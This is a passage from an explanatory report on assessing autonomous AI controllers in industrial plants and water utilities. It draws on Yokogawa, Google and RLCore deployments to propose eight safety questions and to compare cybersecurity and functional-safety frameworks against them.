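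The automation company Yokogawa trained an AI model for the job on a simulator of the plant, using reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and learns to favour those that earn a reward. Engineers then checked what the model would have done during past problems, and for six months operators read its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The AI then set the valves itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022 (Yokogawa, 2022). The plant adopted it permanently a year later, and Yokogawa (2023) reported a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control.

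Fixed rules limit the model's outputs. The plant's alarms, emergency shutdown and interlocks (which block an action unless its conditions are met) stay active, and operators can stop the AI. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier" and that the model had run for more than four years without model-related problems. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's report of the talk.

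Four years without a problem is a good record, but if problems arise at a steady rate, it shows with 95% confidence only that they occur less often than about once every 16 months. The 35-day trial alone could show only that they occur less often than once every 12 days. Any claim that the column is safe has to rest mainly on the interlocks and the emergency shutdown.

Stopping the AI also means that a person has to adjust these two valves by hand, about 96 times a day. The distributed control system, the computer system that runs the rest of the plant, never managed them automatically. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say they can simply go back to normal operation with that system. But the AI has spared operators some 140,000 adjustments in four years, and anyone who joined the team after 2022 may never have done the job.

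During the trial, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Staff later put the model's reliability at 100%. Lee and White warn of both attitudes, since people may second-guess an AI system or stop checking it because it usually works. The phone calls also showed that some operators were unsure of their authority to switch the AI off, which an assessor would want to know.

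The accounts differ on whether the model changed. According to Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. Plant staff later reported that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after a shutdown. Both accounts can be true if the old model still worked but the engineers replaced it with a better one. The 35-day result belongs to the earlier version, so an assessor would need to know when each version was in use.

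Yokogawa has since put several coordinated AI agents in direct control of acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The process strips deadly hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. Yokogawa introduced the agents in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions (Yokogawa, 2025). In early results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gases, though a detailed evaluation was still under way.

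### Google's data centres

From 2016, Google's AI controller only recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and operators carried them out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found this too much work and asked whether the company could get similar savings without it. So the human-in-the-loop arrangement ended partly because of the work it made for operators, which would probably be a burden in use C too.

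Every five minutes, the AI takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and picks the one predicted to use the least energy within its safety limits. It discards any action in which it has low confidence. The AI runs in the cloud and checks its choice against limits the operators defined. The data centre's control system then checks the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out.

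If the AI breaks a limit, the cooling system automatically moves to a neutral state without sudden changes. Operators can also switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time. Cooling was 12% more efficient than its historical level when direct control began and around 30% more efficient nine months later. Google had deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings.

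Unlike the chemical column at Yokkaichi, the cooling system has automatic rules to fall back on. It also has less potential to hurt people, since overheated servers would mostly interrupt a service. On the nuclear regulators' chart, the cooling system would probably be in region two, for AI that acts but has little effect on safety. The column would be in region four, where failure could be serious, unless the plant's other barriers made a serious failure unlikely.

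### What went wrong in two cooling plants

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) adapted Google's approach to a university campus and a commercial building with shops, apartments and a clinic. They describe the core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts both of these sites as confirmed reinforcement learning, but not the data centre system, because no public primary source rules out that it used ordinary predictive control. Cooling at the two sites used 9% and 13% less energy under the AI than under the conventional rules.

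The most useful part of Luo and colleagues' work is its list of what went wrong. Early versions of the model predicted energy use accurately but did not account for the controller's actions. The old rules had kept many settings constant, so the historical data showed little about the effects of changing them. The team found the fault by testing whether the model reproduced a few dozen known relationships, such as the energy wasted by running too many chillers on a light load. A dosing model trained on records from the old PLC loop could have the same fault. It might predict tomorrow's chlorine level well but be wrong about the effect of a higher dose, and testing its accuracy on past data would not reveal this.

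Setting limits was hard because the building managers had never before had to write down every unacceptable situation, though they could easily tell whether a particular one was acceptable. They and the engineers wrote 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on results such as water temperature. The software could guarantee the limits on actions, but limits on results depended on predictions, so the controller sometimes broke them, about as often as the conventional rules did. Occasionally the limits contradicted each other and left no permitted action, and the conventional rules took over.

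Sensors also caused trouble. In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main pipe. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave the permitted 45°F in the main pipe. This worked because the limit applied to the pipe sensor. If the pipe sensor had drifted, the controller would have followed it to the wrong temperature, just as use C would follow a fouled chlorine sensor.

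A water utility could copy the experiment's daily alternation between AI and conventional control. The team did this for about three months at each site to compare the two methods fairly, so the conventional fallback ran dozens of times in varied weather. In 5% of its decisions, the controller also chose a promising action that it was unsure about, in order to learn from the result. With a decision every five minutes, it did this about 14 times a day. A shopping centre can tolerate being slightly warm for a while, but such experiments would be unacceptable at a waterworks. A utility should require in its contract that the vendor never lets a dosing model experiment on the city's water.

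### From cooling to chemical doses

At the drinking water plant in Drayton Valley, Canada, an AI agent now adjusts the set point for coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together so that filters can catch them. RLCore, which sells the agent, reports in *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* that the agent cut chemical use by 13% and works within guardrails that operators manage. The company also reports a "95% increase in response time", which presumably means a faster response.

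In June 2026 RLCore launched a product that keeps learning while it works alongside a plant's existing controls, according to Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune*. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* lists chemical dosing, pumping and aeration among the most effective uses. A buyer would have to decide in advance how much the model may change between tests.

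A study of a task much closer to use C has only just started. Carollo Engineers (2026) will lead a full-scale trial of machine learning for chloramination (disinfection with compounds of chlorine and ammonia) at a wastewater treatment plant. The Los Angeles County Sanitation Districts are taking part, and the researchers plan to write guidance that other utilities can adapt, according to Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning*.

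Other operators keep the AI as an adviser. At a plant in Tucson, operators followed an AI model's recommendations on aeration 65% of the time between April 2022 and July 2024, and saved an estimated 15% to 20% of the power, according to *Development and deployment of data driven optimization models*. In the other 35% of cases, some operators may have been too busy to follow the recommendation, but at other times an experienced operator thought the AI was wrong. A utility thinking of removing the human should find out how often the operator was right.

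The US Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) describes a system that detects cyberattacks on the power grid and locates their source with 95% accuracy. The system informs the people who defend the grid but does not control the grid itself. Its developers plan to study hallucinations next, because a false finding could hide a real attack.

### Eight questions for an AI controller

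These cases suggest eight questions that any assessment of an AI controller should cover. Each needs a fuller answer than "yes", as the fallback at Yokkaichi shows.

1. What limits the AI's outputs? At Google's data centres, the local control system enforces its own limits, so a fault in the cloud cannot remove them. If only the AI enforces a limit, one fault can defeat both.
2. Does an independent system protect people when the AI and its limits both fail? The chemical plant has an emergency shutdown. Such a system needs its own sensors.
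3. Has anyone tested the fallback, and in what conditions? A test on a calm day says little about a flood.
4. How does the plant detect conditions outside the AI's training range? Google's controller rejects actions in which it has low confidence, but a model can be confident and wrong. A simple limit on river cloudiness is a useful second check.
5. How long does a person have to intervene, and how long does it take? An operator who first phones a colleague has used up some of that time.
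6. Can the staff still do the job by hand? The answer should include how many of them can, and for how many days.
7. Who approves a change to the model, and what must the new version pass? The team at the two cooling plants retrained its model every day, so it needed an automatic test.
8. Which network paths lead into the plant? Google's design depends on constant communication with the cloud, the kind of standing connection into a plant that CISA and ASD's ACSC advise against.

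### Where each framework answers

In the table, "required" means that an organisation cannot reach a level or claim to meet the standard without the safeguard. "Recommended" means that the framework advises it. "Implied" means that a general clause would cover it if an assessor thought to apply the clause to an AI controller. Brackets give the supporting clause or subject. Where three models share a column, the mark is for the one that covers the safeguard best.

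| Question | C2M2 | SANS, CSA and OWASP models | NIST's AI framework | CISA and ASD's ACSC | Lee and White | IEC 61508 and 61511 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on outputs | Absent | Implied (CSA, model security) | Implied (Measure, safety) | Recommended (4.1) | Recommended (section 6) | Absent |
| Independent protection | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied (4.2) | Recommended (section 4) | Required (SIL) |
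| Tested fallback | Implied (continuity exercises) | Implied (OWASP, Level 3) | Recommended (Measure, failing safely) | Recommended (2.4, 3.4) | Implied (section 5) | Implied (safe state) |
| Conditions outside the training range | Absent | Implied (OWASP, Level 3) | Recommended (Map, knowledge limits) | Recommended (4.1) | Recommended (section 7) | Absent |
| Time to intervene | Absent | Implied (OWASP, Level 2) | Implied (Manage, disengaging the AI) | Implied (4.1) | Recommended (section 3) | Implied (automatic response) |
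| Manual skill | Absent | Absent | Absent | Recommended (1.3) | Recommended (section 5) | Absent |
| Control of model changes | Required for MIL1 (ASSET-4a) | Recommended (CSA, model security) | Implied (Measure, monitoring) | Recommended (3.3, 4.1) | Recommended (section 7) | Required, for protection software only |
| Network paths | Required for MIL2 (ACCESS-2d) | Implied (SANS, agents' permissions) | Implied (secure and resilient) | Recommended (2.4, 4.1) | Implied (section 6) | Implied (independence) |

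Some of these marks are matters of judgement, especially the choice between "implied" and "absent". For example, a generous assessor might decide that C2M2's monitoring practices imply detection of unfamiliar conditions.

A column for ISO/IEC 42001 would read "implied" throughout, because the standard leaves the choice of safeguards to the operator. The EU's AI Act, where it applies, requires protection against attacks and a way to override the AI, and covers most of the rest only through general duties. Montana's law does not directly require any of the eight.

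### Scores on one side, pumps on the other

None of the frameworks in the table requires limits on outputs, a tested fallback, detection of unfamiliar conditions, enough time to intervene, or manual skill. The four "required" marks are for approving changes, restricting access, and independent protection, which engineers demanded long before AI controllers existed.

The table largely supports the suspicion that no framework both scores organisations and covers physical control in any depth. C2M2 has the most detailed scoring rules but five "absent" marks. The guidance on OT and the nuclear regulators' paper have no "absent" marks, but they also have no levels. IEC 61508 has levels, but these SILs apply to individual safety functions, and an operator cannot add them up to learn how well it manages AI.

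Two frameworks fit the pattern less neatly. OWASP's model for agents contributes more to the table than the SANS questionnaire does, and it scores each agent's governance separately. NIST's AI framework gives no score but still omits independent protection and manual skill, so leaving out a score does not by itself make a framework more relevant to the plant.

The test also favours documents about plants, because its questions come from plants. If the questions had been about supplier contracts, customer data or finding unapproved chatbots, the models from CSA and OWASP would have done well and IEC 61508 would have been almost no help.

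One explanation is that cybersecurity specialists wrote most of the scored models and asked about the failures they knew best. If so, the gap is accidental and a later version could close it. A less likely explanation is that a scored question has to suit every organisation. Any operator can say whether somebody approves changes, whereas a limit on chlorine doesn't apply to a railway. But "In the past year, did the operator test the fallback in the hardest conditions it expects?" would suit a railway, a refinery and a waterworks, and the Department of Energy could add it to C2M2 without changing the scoring rules.

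### Whether functional safety already covers the gap

A safety engineer might answer that plant safety engineering already covers the missing questions, since an emergency shutdown works the same way whether a neural network or a worn valve caused the problem. Staff at Yokkaichi reasoned this way when they said they were not worried about the AI because the plant had safety instrumentation.

This answer is convincing for the worst accidents at plants with such systems. It also explains why a four-year record at one column can be good enough for permanent use. But many waterworks have only a simple cut-off, and buying an AI controller does not require them to install anything better.

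Harm can also occur without triggering any protection system. Suppose the example utility's outlet closes when chlorine falls below 0.3 milligrams per litre, and use C holds the level at 0.4 for a week. The outlet stays open, but chlorine decays as water travels, so homes at the far end of the pipes might receive water with almost none left. A cautious engineer could raise the trip point to 0.5, but this would cut off the supply more often.

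After a trip, the city still needs water, so people have to run the plant, perhaps for days. As the table shows, IEC 61508 and 61511 do not address manual skill, output limits or unfamiliar conditions, which determine how often the plant trips and how well it recovers. Where a plant has functional safety, it therefore covers the most dangerous part of the gap and leaves the rest to the operator.

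### Three tools for use C

The example utility could combine a system-level grading, the OT guidance and a maturity model. The results below reuse findings from the earlier examples.

| Step | Tool | Result for use C |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the system | The nuclear regulators' chart and a SIL calculation | Region four, and the chlorine cut-off needs SIL 2 |
| Test its safeguards | The eight questions, with measures from the guidance on OT | Nobody has tried the fallback with a fouled sensor, and only two of eight operators have dosed by hand for a full shift in the past year |
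| Check the habits that keep the answers true | C2M2, applied to the treatment works | MIL1 for assets, because nobody keeps old versions of the dosing model |

The utility grades its uses first so that it can decide where to spend its time. Use A would not need the eight questions as long as it drafts routine letters, and use B would need only a few. If the utility started with C2M2 instead, its staff could spend two days on 356 practices before asking about the sensor.

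The three results should stay separate, because a good C2M2 level cannot make up for an untested fallback. The utility could let use C set doses by itself only while dated evidence supports each of the eight answers. When a piece of evidence expires, for example because the vendor has supplied a new version, the old loop would take over until somebody repeats the test. This rule would give the vendor a reason to bundle small updates, which is probably an advantage.

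Under that rule, use C would lose its autonomy today, and the utility would need a way to restore it. One possible model is Yokkaichi, where operators typed in the AI's recommendations for six months. That worked partly because they were already moving the valves by hand, so reading a recommendation first added little work. At the utility, a PLC did the dosing before the AI was installed, so approving 288 doses a day would be new work for operators.

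The phased introduction in the guidance on AI agents would suit use C better. In the first wet season, the utility could compare the AI's doses with the old loop's without applying them, which would expose wild suggestions before they could affect the water. This comparison could not show how the water responds to the AI's doses, because it would never receive them. The early models at the two cooling plants lacked that kind of knowledge. A second stage would therefore let the AI move the dose slightly above or below the old loop's, with an engineer present and samples tested by hand.

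### What the combination still lacks

A utility that did all this would still have no pass mark for the AI itself. Lee and White found no method for quantifying AI failures, so the utility would have to guess about use C when choosing between a SIL 2 and a SIL 3 cut-off. It could design for the worse case from the start, but it would then be paying for better hardware because nobody can quantify the AI's failures.

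The eight questions also apply to only one controller at a time. At Fadhili, several agents run one process together, so an assessor could get eight good answers for each agent and still miss a fault in how they interact. The assessor also needs answers for the group as a whole, particularly about the fallback, because if one agent is stopped, the others may continue to act as if it were still working.

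The utility also would not know how its results compare with those of other operators. Operators keep their C2M2 results private, and published experience with AI controllers comes from processes quite different from chlorine dosing. The best evidence would come from other plants using the same dosing model, whose records of blocked doses, fallback tests and returns to manual control could replace some of the guesswork in the SIL calculation. A buyer could make yearly sharing of these records, with plant names removed, a condition of the contract.
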